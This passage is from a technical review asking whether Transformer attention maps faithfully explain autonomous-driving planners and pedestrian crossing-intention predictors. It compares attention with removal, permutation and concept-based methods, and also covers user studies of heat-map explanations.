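where Δ*v*ₒ is the change in planned speed and ADEₒ is the average distance between the old and new paths. An object counts as relevant if its score is above 1. The two thresholds come from a control experiment in which the researchers merely changed the order of the objects in the input. This alone shifted the plan, in 1% of cases by more than these amounts.

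They compared these scores with three ways of combining attention: the last layer alone, the sum over all layers and heads, which PlanT's developers had used, and rollout. Last-layer attention was the worst at every setting, as it was in the driving-action model, which also uses self-attention. Summing found more of the relevant objects than rollout but raised more false alarms.

These are the sum's recall (the share of relevant objects it flagged) and precision (the share of flagged objects that were relevant).

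| Road | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one flagged object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, one lane each way | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Straight, several lanes each way | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Intersection, one lane each way | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Intersection, several lanes each way | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

The recall and precision columns use different cutoffs, each chosen to give the best result for that measure, so no single setting achieves both.

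Attention tended to be highest on the object directly ahead. On a simple road, that object is usually the only one that can affect the plan, so recall is high. But it often has no effect, for example because it is moving fast enough, so precision is low. In one intersection scene, attention picked out a vehicle ahead that was leaving the intersection but not one crossing the car's path. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that this pattern comes from PlanT's training, since the program it imitates sets its speed based on the object ahead.

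Some of the errors may come from the rule that turned attention into a yes-or-no answer. The rule ranks the objects by attention, finds the first one that got at least β times as much as the next, and flags everything down to that point. If three objects have attention scores of 30, 25 and 5, and β is 1.1, the setting for the recall figures, the rule flags only the first object, because 30 is 1.2 times 25. It misses the second despite its high score. Recall of about 48% for two relevant objects is close to the 50% that a method would get by always finding one of them. The ranking itself could be better than these figures suggest.

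The low precision has a similar weakness, because an object that changes the planned speed by 1.5 metres per second (over 5 kilometres per hour) counts as irrelevant. Still, the results are strong evidence against the usual interpretation of PlanT's attention, because removing the object it marks as most important often has little effect on the plan.

### Removing objects without using attention

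Changing a planner's input can reveal mistakes that an attention map would not. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) moved roadworks from the car's lane to the opposite lane, and the model still swerved as if the roadworks were in its way. When they removed the traffic cones but left the warning sign, the model didn't react to the obstacle. An attention map might have highlighted the roadworks in either lane, but it couldn't have shown that the model swerved whichever lane they were in.

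In *CADET*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used removal to audit SparseDrive, a planner that works from camera images, without changing its parameters. For each detected road user, they set the features that represent it to zero just before the planning stage and measured how much the planned path changed. They couldn't have inspected the attention weights, because SparseDrive calculates attention with a fast method that never stores them. So the supposed advantage of Transformers, that anyone can display their attention weights, isn't always available in practice.

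To decide which road users ought to matter, the researchers used geometry. Each one gets a plausibility score

$$\rho=c\cdot\max(\pi,\tau)\cdot\omega$$

where *c* is the detector's confidence, π measures overlap with the car's path, τ rises as a collision gets closer in time, and ω depends on the type of road user. In 81 frames from nuScenes, removing a road user with a high score changed the path by 0.046 on average, relative to its original size. Removing one with a low score changed it by 0.005, about a ninth as much. But the most influential low-scoring road user in each frame had an average effect of 0.048.

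Guo and colleagues take this last figure as evidence that the planner occasionally relies on things that can't matter. The comparison exaggerates the problem because it sets the largest effect among many irrelevant road users against the average effect of the relevant ones, and each frame contained about 50 road users.

CADET's definition of relevance also suits pedestrians poorly. A person standing still at the curb, outside the car's path, has a π and a τ of zero and therefore a plausibility of zero, whatever ω is. If the planner slowed down in case that person stepped out, CADET would treat its dependence on the pedestrian as spurious and could remove it. CADET's masking step slightly raised the planner's average path error, from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, and its collision rate, from 0% to 0.08%.

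### A medical model where the two maps disagree

*TransUNet-GradCAM* (Asare, Sagoe and colleagues, 2025) compares attention rollout with Grad-CAM in a model that outlines diabetic foot ulcers in photographs. The model is mostly convolutional, with a six-layer Transformer in the middle. Experts had marked the wound in each photograph, so the researchers could measure how much of each map fell inside it. They also ran two tests of faithfulness, one that deleted the highlighted pixels and one that added them to an empty image.

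| Measure, on 200 images | Grad-CAM | Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the map inside the wound | 0.871 | 0.102 |
| Brightest point inside the wound | 95.9% | 86.6% |
| Insertion minus deletion | −0.116 | −0.069 |

Grad-CAM's maps looked much better to anyone who expected the model to rely on the wound, but the researchers rated rollout as more faithful because its score on the last measure was closer to zero (p = 0.038). They describe the difference as small, and it wasn't significant in an earlier test on 50 images.

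The example illustrates how much a plausible map can differ from a faithful one, but it is weak evidence for rollout. In the usual version of this test, a good map gets a positive score, because adding the pixels it ranks as most important should quickly restore the prediction and deleting them should quickly destroy it. Both scores here are negative. If the tests cover the whole image and use the same filler, a random pixel order should score about zero, so both maps would be worse than random. The researchers don't report a random baseline.

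Rollout may also explain only part of this model, because much of the model's information travels through convolutional connections that bypass the Transformer, and rollout leaves these out. When Asare and colleagues trained a version without the Transformer, its overlap with the experts' outlines was 0.808, compared with 0.804 for the full model, and the difference wasn't significant. The full model may still use its Transformer, however.

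### What masking does to the input

Masked images differ from a model's training data, and how much this distorts a test depends partly on what fills the masked areas. Zhu and colleagues point out that black patches can be extreme values for a network whose input is normalised, and that the edges of a patch can attract attention. They therefore used the average colour, and repeated the test with zeroed tokens and blocked attention. Each of these three ways of masking has its own side effects, and the order of the middle-ranked methods changed between them.

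The filler can also hide an effect. Zhu and colleagues note that explanations based on a black reference image are insensitive to black objects, which is a serious flaw when many cars and clothes are dark. Similarly, blacking out a pedestrian in a dark coat at night changes few pixel values, so the model might still detect a human shape.

Simulators and object lists make more natural tests possible. Removing a parked car from PlanT's input leaves an ordinary scene. But the remaining objects may move to different positions in the list, and the control experiment by Lusvarghi and Gozalvez shows that order alone can affect the plan. Any masking test needs a similar estimate of how much the output varies when nothing important has changed.

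Random masking is a useful baseline, but it is easy to beat because the masked pixels are scattered and most of the hidden content can be inferred from their neighbours. A heat map usually masks whole regions. This difference may explain some of attention's large advantage over random masking in the object detector. A stricter control would use an attention map from another scene, which would mask regions of similar size in the wrong places.

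How researchers score the test matters too. Most of these studies measured how much the model's performance fell, which assumes that the inputs the model relies on improve its predictions. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso et al., 2026) found that this often isn't true of models that predict where vehicles will go. It estimated how much each surrounding road user contributed to a prediction's accuracy by adding that road user to many different combinations of the others. A few road users improved the prediction and many made it worse, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

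A faithful attention map should highlight an input the model relies on, even if that input makes its predictions worse. Masking such an input would raise accuracy, so the map would score worse on a test based on accuracy. For a model that predicts whether a pedestrian will cross, the change in predicted probability is therefore a better measure of reliance than the change in accuracy. If masking a parked van lowers the predicted probability of crossing from 0.8 to 0.3, the model was relying on the van, whether or not the pedestrian crossed.

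## Which inputs do pedestrian predictors rely on, and does attention reveal them?

Predictors trained on PIE appear to depend most on the pedestrian's bounding box and the car's speed, and least on body pose. Researchers found this by shuffling inputs and training models without some of them. In some of these models, several inputs share one token, so attention weights couldn't have shown which of those inputs mattered. Where attention figures and removal experiments exist for the same model, they agree only in part.

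### Shuffling inputs within similar traffic

*Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) measures how much five predictors depend on four inputs: the bounding box, body pose, vehicle speed and a square image crop that includes some of the surroundings. SingleRNN, SFRNN and PCPA are recurrent models, CAPformer is a Transformer, and VMIGI is a graph network, which passes information between linked nodes. All five learned from the same training samples from the PIE dataset.

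The task differed from the benchmark's. The models received the 15 frames before the moment the pedestrian and the driver noticed each other, and predicted whether the pedestrian would be crossing half a second later, so their scores are not comparable with scores for predictions one to two seconds ahead.

Ordinary permutation can produce strange combinations. It might give a speed of 50 km/h, taken from an open road, to a pedestrian in front of a car waiting at a red light. The model has hardly ever encountered such a case, so its errors may come from the strangeness of the input. Azarmi and colleagues reduced this problem by shuffling values only among samples from similar traffic. They sorted 892 samples into 16 overlapping sets by features such as the type of road, the traffic light, the distance to the pedestrian and whether the car was accelerating. They call the method context-aware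 permutation feature importance. The importance of input *i* is

$$\text{PI}_i=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(M_{\text{baseline}}-M_{\text{permuted}}^{(j)}\right)$$

where *M* is a score such as accuracy and *N* is the number of shuffles, which equals the number of samples in the set. If a model's accuracy is 0.87 and three shuffles lower it to 0.79, 0.77 and 0.78, the importance is (0.08 + 0.10 + 0.09) / 3 = 0.09.

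Averaged over all models and contexts, shuffling the bounding box lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, vehicle speed by 5.1, the local image by 4.7 and pose by 1.3. For individual models, Azarmi and colleagues report losses in AUC, in percentage points:

| Model | Bounding box | Vehicle speed | Local image | Pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleRNN (recurrent) | 6.6 | not given | not given | not given |
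| SFRNN (recurrent) | 7.6 | not given | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| PCPA (recurrent) | 7.2 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| CAPformer (Transformer) | 8.1 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| VMIGI (graph) | 8.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 1.3 |

The inputs rank in the same order in all three models with complete figures, and CAPformer differs from PCPA by less than one point on every input. Azarmi and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that the inputs matter for the task itself, regardless of architecture. But all five models were trained on the same recordings, so they could also have learned the same shortcut, one that works only on PIE.

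The method treats a recurrent network and a Transformer the same way, so the Transformer has no advantage here. CAPformer's attention weights could not have produced this ranking, because the design that Lorenzo and colleagues published combines each frame's box, pose and speed into a single token. Attention among these tokens can show which frame got more weight, but not whether the box or the speed was responsible. One version also weighs the video branch against the other inputs, but it treats those inputs as a single group.

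ADAPT, the model in *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction*, joins speed (1 number), the bounding box (4) and pose (36) into 41 numbers per frame before applying any attention. The attention weights between its input streams can therefore show only how much weight the model puts on motion as a whole, not on speed, box or pose separately. The paper reports tests that replace parts of the architecture to measure their value, but none that remove speed.

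### What the average losses leave out

The importance of an input varied with the traffic. Bounding boxes mattered less for distant pedestrians, and the local image mattered most for pedestrians close to the car. Pose mattered more when the car was stationary, with its importance for VMIGI rising to 3.4 points.

The low average for pose contradicts several earlier studies. Lorenzo and colleagues found that 44.5% of the pose values in PIE's training data and 31.0% in its test data were missing because the pose estimation program had failed. The score therefore measures how useful these estimates are, not how useful body language is. The image crop also shows posture, so a model may lose little when only the pose input is wrong.

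Shuffling within a context makes the inputs more realistic but hides any dependence on something that all samples in the set have in common. For example, when the car is stopped, every sample has a speed of zero, so shuffling the speeds changes nothing and their measured importance is zero, even though the model might be predicting "will cross" because the speed is zero.

### The speed shortcut

Lorenzo and colleagues had already found a much greater dependence on speed. They trained CAPformer on PIE with different combinations of inputs and averaged the results over eight random seeds:

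| Inputs | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle speed alone | 0.834 | 0.743 |
| Image, box, pose and speed | 0.808 | 0.716 |
| Image and box | 0.639 | 0.456 |
| Image alone | 0.636 | 0.454 |
| Box alone | 0.535 | 0.160 |
| Pose alone | 0.500 | 0.000 |

A model given no information about the pedestrian did slightly better than one given all the inputs. Lorenzo and colleagues attribute this to the way PIE was recorded, with a human driver who usually slowed down or stopped when someone was about to cross. In most of the crossing samples, the car was already nearly stationary one to two seconds before the person stepped out. They conclude that a model trained on speed learns what the driver does rather than how to anticipate the pedestrian.

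This would be a serious flaw in an automated car, which is supposed to use the prediction to help decide whether to brake. If the model predicts a crossing only after the car slows, and the car waits for that prediction before slowing, neither happens. Lorenzo and colleagues therefore argue that speed should be an output of an automated vehicle, not an input to its perception.

Their argument is strong, but some use of speed is legitimate. Pedestrians watch approaching cars, and many cross because a car is slowing down. Speed can therefore help to predict what they will do even if the driver never noticed them. PIE has too few cases in which braking and crossing don't occur together, such as when someone steps out in front of a car that isn't braking. Lorenzo and colleagues suggest creating these cases in a driving simulator, with real people taking part through virtual reality.

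The AUC of 0.535 for the box greatly understates how much information boxes contain. Achaji and colleagues trained a box-only Transformer that reached an accuracy of 0.88 on the same dataset. Lorenzo and colleagues used the same settings for all input combinations and trained only briefly, which may have suited some inputs badly.

Shuffling speed lowered CAPformer's AUC by only 5.2 points, while training it without speed lowered AUC by 17.5 points (from 0.808 to 0.633). This gap is harder to explain, because a retrained model can learn to make up for a missing input and would normally lose less. The two studies trained and tested the model differently, but the shuffling method is probably part of the reason, since exchanging speeds among cars in similar situations often replaces a speed with a similar one.

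A second experiment by Azarmi and colleagues supports this explanation. They took samples in which a pedestrian crossed while the car slowed down, and replaced the car's speeds with those of cars travelling at a constant speed. AUC fell by 12.8 points and F1 by 9.7. They then took samples in which the pedestrian did not cross and the car kept a constant speed, and substituted the speeds of slowing cars. AUC fell by 7.8 points and F1 by 10.3. It is unclear which samples these scores cover, since AUC needs both people who cross and people who don't. But the losses are larger than the average of about 5 points from shuffling within a context.

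To reduce this dependence, Azarmi and colleagues replaced speed with the rate at which the distance between the car and the pedestrian changes, and retrained the three recurrent models. The models' scores did not improve, but the same exchanges lowered AUC less, by 6.9 points in the first experiment and 4.8 in the second. The new input only partly removes the shortcut, because the distance to a pedestrian standing at the curb ahead shrinks at nearly the speed of the car.

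### Pedestrians who cross in front of an accelerating car

If the models have learned to associate slow cars with crossing pedestrians, they should do badly when someone crosses while the car speeds up. The 892 samples include 17 such cases. PCPA detected 7 of them, CAPformer and VMIGI 5 each, and SingleRNN 2. SFRNN detected either 2 or 5; the exact number is unclear because its reported accuracy and F1 don't match.

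Seventeen samples are too few for a precise estimate. CAPformer detected 5 of them (29%), but its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 53%. PCPA detected two more, but that is too small a difference to justify preferring it to CAPformer.

The models also did badly when the car had a green light, with CAPformer detecting 13 of 28 crossings. In all of those samples, the car was turning into the road the pedestrian was crossing. None of the models received the car's steering angle or heading, so the missing information may explain these errors better than the speed shortcut does.

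The failures with accelerating cars are consistent with the shortcut but don't prove it, since these cases are also rare in training. A simple check would be to replace the speed readings for the 17 pedestrians with those from cars that were slowing down. If the models then detected most of these pedestrians, that would show that the original speeds caused the failures.

### Attention shares in the Multi-Context Fusion Transformer

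Li and colleagues report the most detailed attention figures for a crossing predictor. Their Multi-Context Fusion Transformer (MFT) groups its inputs into four contexts: the pedestrian's behaviour, such as walking or looking at the car; their location, given by the bounding box; the motion of the vehicle; and the environment, which covers crosswalks, traffic lights and similar features. In the final attention step, a summary token divides its attention among itself and one token for each context. Li and colleagues show these shares for three correct predictions:

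| Scene | Prediction | Largest shares of final attention |
|---|---|---|
| Person standing at a crosswalk and looking at the car | will cross | environment 74.5%, summary token 13.1%, behaviour 9.4% |
| Person walking along the roadside | will not cross | location 53.1% |
| Woman walking towards a crosswalk near a pedestrian sign | will cross | environment 80.4% |

They interpret the third scene as showing how much traffic infrastructure contributed to the prediction. The explanation is plausible, since people often cross at crosswalks. Their removal experiments offer a partial check. These are the accuracies of the full model and of versions without some of the contexts, which they presumably trained separately:

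| Context removed | JAAD-beh | JAAD-all | PIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Behaviour | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Vehicle motion | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Environment | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| All three | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Li and colleagues always kept the location as an input because the model cannot identify the pedestrian without it, so there is no comparable figure for the context that dominated the second scene.

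Removing the environment lowered accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.05, although it got about three quarters or more of the attention in two of the three scenes. But those attention shares come from individual scenes, while the accuracy figures are averages over whole test sets. A fairer comparison uses the final attention averaged over each test set, which Li and colleagues report separately for the four attention heads. On both versions of JAAD, three heads gave the environment the most attention (39% to 65%). On JAAD-all, removing the environment also lowered accuracy more than removing any other context. On JAAD-beh, removing behaviour lowered accuracy slightly more (0.06 against 0.05), but accuracy varied by about 0.01 between training runs, so the order may be due to chance.

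On PIE, one head gave 49.3% of its attention to vehicle motion, and another gave 47.0% to behaviour. Of the contexts tested, removing vehicle motion hurt predictions most and removing behaviour hurt them least. The attention shares alone would not have shown which of the two mattered more.

The other scores make it even less clear how much the environment matters. When Li and colleagues removed the environment input on JAAD-beh, accuracy fell but AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.77. Recall dropped from 0.86 to 0.53, which suggests that the model still ranked pedestrians well but made too few positive predictions. On PIE, AUC was 0.89 for the full model, 0.93 without behaviour, 0.92 without the environment and 0.80 without vehicle motion. The two increases could be due to chance, since the full model's AUC varied by about 0.03 between runs. The drop without vehicle motion is much larger and fits the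 speed shortcut.

### Why the shares are not importance scores

The shares in the example scenes come from the last of four steps:

1. Within each context, a token collects information from the 16 frames.
2. The four context tokens and the summary token exchange information.
3. Each context token collects information from its own frames again.
4. The summary token attends to itself and the four context tokens.

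By the fourth step, the environment token also contains information about the car, the pedestrian's behaviour and their location. If, for example, 40% of its content came from other contexts in the second step, 29.8 points of its 74.5% share in the first scene would belong to those contexts and only 44.7 to the environment. The real proportion is unknown, and a network doesn't divide its information so neatly. But the exchange is unlikely to be small, because the context tokens attended more to each other than to themselves in the second step.

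The apparent explanation also depends on which step is examined. In the second step, the summary token attended mainly to the location, with a share of up to 91.9% in one head on JAAD-beh. In the fourth step, most heads on the same dataset attended most to the environment. An engineer who displayed only one of these steps could conclude that the model relied mostly on the pedestrian's position or mostly on the street, depending on the step.

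Li and colleagues also built a version that replaces the fourth step with a plain average, which gives every token equal weight. Its accuracy was lower by 0.04 on JAAD-beh, 0.02 on JAAD-all and 0.01 on PIE, but its AUC was higher on all three. The uneven weights therefore add little to the model's performance. The original MFT may still rely on them, because the version with equal weights may have learned to work differently.

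Even if the environment's share of attention were faithful, it would not identify the feature responsible, because this context combines seven attributes on PIE and eight on JAAD. Individual attributes are easy to test in MFT because each has a name and a value. In the scene with the woman, an engineer could change "crosswalk present" to "crosswalk absent", keep everything else the same and run the model again. If the predicted probability of crossing hardly changed, the explanation based on infrastructure would have to rest on another feature, such as the sign.

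Removal experiments can also be misleading. The model in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* has almost uniform attention maps. Removing its position features lowered F1 by 0.04, removing the gaze and hesitation features lowered it by 0.02, and removing the interaction features did not lower it. But the interaction features are products of features from the other groups, so a model trained without them can work out much of the same information. The experiment shows that the interaction features are replaceable, but the original model may still have used them.

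### Average importance and importance in one scene

Permutation importance averages over many pedestrians, while an attention map usually describes one. An input can matter little on average and still decide a particular prediction. The average loss of 1.3 percentage points for pose corresponds to about 12 of the 892 samples. Pose might have been decisive for a pedestrian in one of those samples, and an attention map that highlighted it could be correct.

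Conversely, speed matters a great deal on average but may not matter in a particular scene. A model might predict one pedestrian's action from the box and the image alone, and make the same prediction at any speed. A map of that scene should then give speed little weight. The results from Azarmi and colleagues therefore couldn't confirm or refute MFT's attention shares for a single scene, even if the models were the same.

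Accuracy also stays the same when the predicted probability of crossing changes without passing the threshold, for example from 0.95 to 0.55. To check an attention map of one scene, an engineer has to change the inputs in that scene and measure the change in probability.

Li and colleagues also averaged attention over a test set, which makes it comparable in scope with permutation importance. However, an input's large average share of attention is no better proof that the model depends on it than a large share in one scene.

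### The closest existing comparison

A brief literature search found no study that compares attention with input importance scene by scene within a single crossing predictor, though one may exist. The closest match is an urban planning study, *Ring-based Spatial Transformer* (Nakayama, Kanamori and Yan, 2026), which trained a Transformer to predict the number of walking trips around railway stations in Tokyo. Each of the model's eight tokens describes the buildings in a 100-metre-wide ring, grouped into 15 types of use.

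Nakayama and colleagues compared the final layer's attention with importance scores from SHAP. The ring closest to the station received the most attention, with a share of 0.155, compared with 0.125 if all rings had received equal attention. But only one of that ring's 15 features was among the 20 that SHAP ranked as most important. The two features SHAP ranked highest were commercial buildings 700 to 800 metres from the station and commercial buildings 400 to 500 metres from it. The researchers say they can't explain why the ring with the most attention contributed so little.

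The mismatch is less clear than it looks. The study ranked single features by SHAP but whole rings by attention, and 15 small contributions can add up to a large one. Adding the SHAP values within each ring would have been fairer. The attention figure also covers all 100 stations, while the SHAP values cover only the 20 in the test set. The model was also unstable. Over 30 training runs, it explained an average of 15% of the variation between test stations, but the researchers analysed the best run, which explained 84%. The study is a useful example of how to set up the comparison, but it is weak evidence of what a crossing predictor would show.

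### How to test attention in a crossing predictor

MFT would be a good model for a direct test. Its code is public, its inputs have names, and it takes 23.2 milliseconds per prediction. The test could work as follows:

1. Train the model with several random seeds and leave it unchanged afterwards.
2. For each test clip, record the share of attention on each of the four contexts, in both the second and the fourth step.
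3. Replace one context at a time with the values from another pedestrian's clip, and repeat this with 50 different pedestrians.
4. Calculate how much the predicted probability of crossing changes on average.
5. Compare the two rankings of the four contexts within each clip.

If *p*(*x*) is the probability for the original clip, the importance of context *c* in that clip is

$$I_c(x)=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{50}\left|p(x)-p\bigl(x_{c\leftarrow k}\bigr)\right|$$

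where the last term is the probability after taking context *c* from pedestrian *k*. For 1,000 clips, this requires 200,000 predictions, which would take less than an hour and a half. The engineer should also keep the direction of each change, which attention shares can't show.

The replacements should come from broadly similar traffic, but not from cars moving in the same way, or the test would miss the dependence on speed. Some contexts also overlap. For example, a moving bounding box and the behaviour context both show that someone is walking, so changing only one may have little effect. Replacing contexts in pairs as well would reveal this overlap, and there are only six pairs to test.

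Attention is useful for explaining single predictions only if it identifies the most important context more often than a fixed map that highlights the same context in every clip. If vehicle motion were the most important context in 60% of PIE clips, a map that always highlighted it would be right 60% of the time. A random guess among the four contexts would be right only 25% of the time, so beating chance is too easy a standard. Since each pedestrian appears in several overlapping clips, the comparison should count pedestrians, not clips.

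Attention could also be tested on a model known to rely mainly on one input. An engineer could change the speed readings in the training data so that they almost always reveal whether the pedestrian crosses, train a new model on that data, and then shuffle the readings to confirm that the model relies on them. A faithful attention map should give vehicle motion a large share of the attention in nearly every clip. If the largest share still went to the environment because a crosswalk was in view, the map would look plausible but be wrong about what the model relies on.

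The same data could show whether attention becomes more useful after calibration. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used removal experiments to learn how much to rely on each head of a language model. MFT has only four heads per attention step, so an engineer could fit a weight for each head on one group of pedestrians and test the combined map on another. If the combined map passed and the plain average of the heads failed, the attention weights would contain the right information, but the usual display would not reveal it.

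## Do attention maps help people, and what else could explain a prediction?

The few available user studies provide little evidence that heat maps help people understand a model or predict what it will do. Explanations based on named concepts have done better, including in a real self-driving car, and some pedestrian predictors use concepts with little loss of accuracy. Some driving models instead generate written explanations, which are easier to follow than a heat map but often don't match the path the model plans.

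### What engineers, assessors and passengers need

If a crossing predictor misses a woman stepping off the curb, the most useful explanation for an engineer debugging it identifies an input that would correct the prediction if changed. The engineer can use an attention map to choose candidate inputs, but has to alter them to see whether the prediction is corrected.

A safety assessor has to judge a model across many situations and can't rely on the developer's word. *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) argues that heat maps are poorly suited to this because they are qualitative and show only correlations. Changing the input and counting the failures gives a failure rate, which an assessor can set a limit on. Developers can also train a model so that its attention maps hide which inputs it uses, so an assessor shouldn't accept the maps alone.

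People inside the car have different questions. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) gives the example of occupants who want to know whether a car that brakes suddenly on a clear road detected a hazard they can't see or malfunctioned. Kim, Yeo and colleagues note in *What and When to Explain?* that explanations can make passengers feel more in control and less anxious. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and Jirotka (2025) found that passengers preferred clear, specific explanations when the car's perception was accurate.

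If a passenger only wants to know whether the car has noticed the person at the curb, a box drawn around each detected pedestrian shows this more directly than an attention map. How much an explanation reassures passengers is a poor measure of its quality, because a misleading display can also reassure them. A safety driver, who may have to take over, needs an explanation that helps them predict what the car will do next.

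### User studies of heat maps

In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) asked whether heat maps help people in tasks where the maps agree with feature importance. They randomly assigned 180 people with no background in computer vision or deep learning to nine groups. All the groups saw predictions from a convolutional network that classifies photographs of birds. Five groups also saw heat maps, with a different method used for each group. Three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw no explanations.

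The participants then judged which images the network would classify correctly. Akula and Zhu calculated two scores from these judgements. Justified positive trust is the share of the network's correct predictions that a participant expected to be correct, and justified negative trust is the share of its errors that the participant expected. Reliance is proportional to the sum of the two. Someone who trusted the network every time would get 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so blind trust doesn't result in a high reliance score.

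The groups shown heat maps did not differ significantly in trust or reliance from the group shown no explanations. Two other kinds of explanation did significantly better than the heat maps. One measured how much a named concept, such as stripes, affected the prediction, and the other showed what change to the image would have led to a different answer. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the usefulness of the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1, and that of the three other kinds between 6.1 and 7.4. The heat maps also did not help people tell a more reliable network from a less reliable one.

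The paper's title is stronger than its experiment supports. None of the five methods, which include Grad-CAM and LIME, displays attention weights, and the network has no attention layer. Akula and Zhu also took the agreement between heat maps and importance from earlier studies and didn't measure it themselves. They give no figures for trust and reliance, and with about 20 people per group, they could have missed a moderate benefit. Their results are better evidence against heat maps as a format than against attention. But an attention map is also a heat map, so even a perfectly faithful one might not help people much.

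*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) tested real attention weights with medical experts, who sorted research articles by study design, such as systematic review or randomized trial. A Transformer helped them and displayed its attention over the text. The model was accurate, but the experts didn't find the weights particularly helpful for explaining its predictions. They preferred brighter text or coloured backgrounds to bars, although bar length shows a weight more precisely. Their opinion of the weights also depended on the display, so such opinions reflect its design as well as the information in the weights.

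### Pedestrian predictors built on concepts

A concept-based model scores its input for a limited number of patterns, such as a crosswalk or the legs of someone walking, and makes its prediction from those scores. Feng, Carballo and colleagues (2024), in *MulCPred*, built a pedestrian predictor of this type. It works as follows:

1. Separate networks process five inputs: a tight image crop, a wider crop, the body pose, the bounding boxes and the car's acceleration.
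2. For each input, the model calculates how strongly each of ten concepts is present, which gives 50 scores.
3. A linear layer multiplies each score by a learned weight and adds up the results for each possible answer.
4. Softmax turns these totals into probabilities.

The total for answer *c* is

$$z_c=\sum_{i=1}^{50}w_{ic}\,s_i$$

where *s*ᵢ is the score for concept *i* and *w*ᵢ꜀ is its weight for that answer. Suppose a crosswalk concept has a score of 0.8 and a weight of 1.5 for "will cross", and a concept for a distant crowd has a score of 0.5 and a weight of −0.6. The crosswalk adds 1.2 to the total and the crowd subtracts 0.3. Unlike attention weights, these weights can be negative, apply directly to the output and stay the same for every pedestrian.

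Training doesn't specify what the concepts mean, so an engineer has to work that out from the training clips with the highest scores for each one. Some concepts are easy to recognise, including one for crosswalks. Others appeared to respond to the upper edge of the image or to black padding. When Feng and colleagues left out a training penalty that keeps the concepts different from one another, all ten concepts for the tight crop learned the same pattern, apparently the padding. Accuracy was as high or slightly higher without the penalty, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

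*Sparse Prototype Network for Explainable Pedestrian Behavior Prediction* (Feng, Carballo and Takeda, 2024) describes a related model whose predictions are explained with prototypes, which are learned vectors that the model compares with its inputs. The model has 50 prototypes, each of which can match any type of input. An engineer interprets a prototype by looking at the training examples closest to it. Four of the model's five inputs pass through small Transformers, so the researchers could have displayed attention weights, but they used the prototypes instead.

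Both papers include PCPA, the recurrent predictor with attention, as a comparison. TITAN is a set of driving videos from Tokyo.

| Model | Test data | Accuracy | F1 | PCPA's accuracy | PCPA's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MulCPred | PIE | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| MulCPred | TITAN | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Sparse Prototype Network | PIE and TITAN | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.45 |

MulCPred therefore lost little or no accuracy. But it predicts only the next frame, a tenth of a second ahead, which is much easier than the usual task of predicting one or two seconds ahead. It might lose more accuracy on that task.

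### Testing concepts and prototypes

Feng and colleagues checked MulCPred with a perturbation test that removes concepts in order of their weights. They ran the same test on the attention weights that PCPA gives to its inputs. On PIE, the area under the curve of the predicted probability was 0.52 for MulCPred and 0.65 for PCPA (lower is better). On TITAN, it was 0.45 for MulCPred and 0.62 for PCPA.

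This is a rare test of attention weights in a crossing predictor, but the procedure favours MulCPred. The test first removes every concept that counts against an answer, then removes the supporting concepts one at a time, and finally puts the opposing ones back. MulCPred's curve therefore ends with only opposing evidence and can fall very low. PCPA's attention weights are never negative, so it has no opposing inputs to put back, and its curve ends with the inputs removed.

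MulCPred also passes this test partly by design, because removing a concept with a positive weight has to lower the total for that answer. The test can't show whether the crosswalk concept responds to crosswalks. An engineer could check that by painting over the crosswalk in the video and measuring whether the concept's score falls.

The researchers also deleted the concepts they couldn't recognise, expecting the rest to work better on unfamiliar video. They kept 13 of the 50 concepts in a model trained on PIE and tested it on TITAN. Accuracy rose from 0.35 to 0.57, which they present as an improvement in generalization. But AUC fell from 0.56 to 0.50, the same as guessing. The deletion probably changed how often the model predicted crossing without making it better at identifying who would cross.

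The Sparse Prototype Network has no comparable test of faithfulness, which would show whether a prediction depended on a given prototype. Its developers measure how easy a prototype is to interpret by scoring how far its strongest matches stand out from its average match. They reason that a prototype that responds strongly to only a few examples is more likely to have a single meaning. One low-scoring prototype responded both to the heads of people standing still and to a car with almost no acceleration.

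In a second, more informative experiment, Feng and colleagues kept only five prototypes. Accuracy was 0.75 with the five whose matches stood out most, and 0.63 with the five that had the largest weights in the final layer. They take this as a sign that selective prototypes contain more useful information. The result also shows that large weights are a poor guide to importance, even in a linear layer. A prototype with a large weight contributes little if its match scores are usually small, just as a large attention weight contributes little if it multiplies a short vector.

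### Concepts in a self-driving car

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, tested concepts on the road. Their method, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), sits in the middle of a car's planning model and converts the planner's summary of the scene into named concepts such as "close to cyclist". The rest of the planner has to use those concepts to choose a path, and a display shows them to the driver. MIT News, in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, reports that the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled scenes. Because the labels name each concept in advance, engineers don't have to guess its meaning the way they do with MulCPred.

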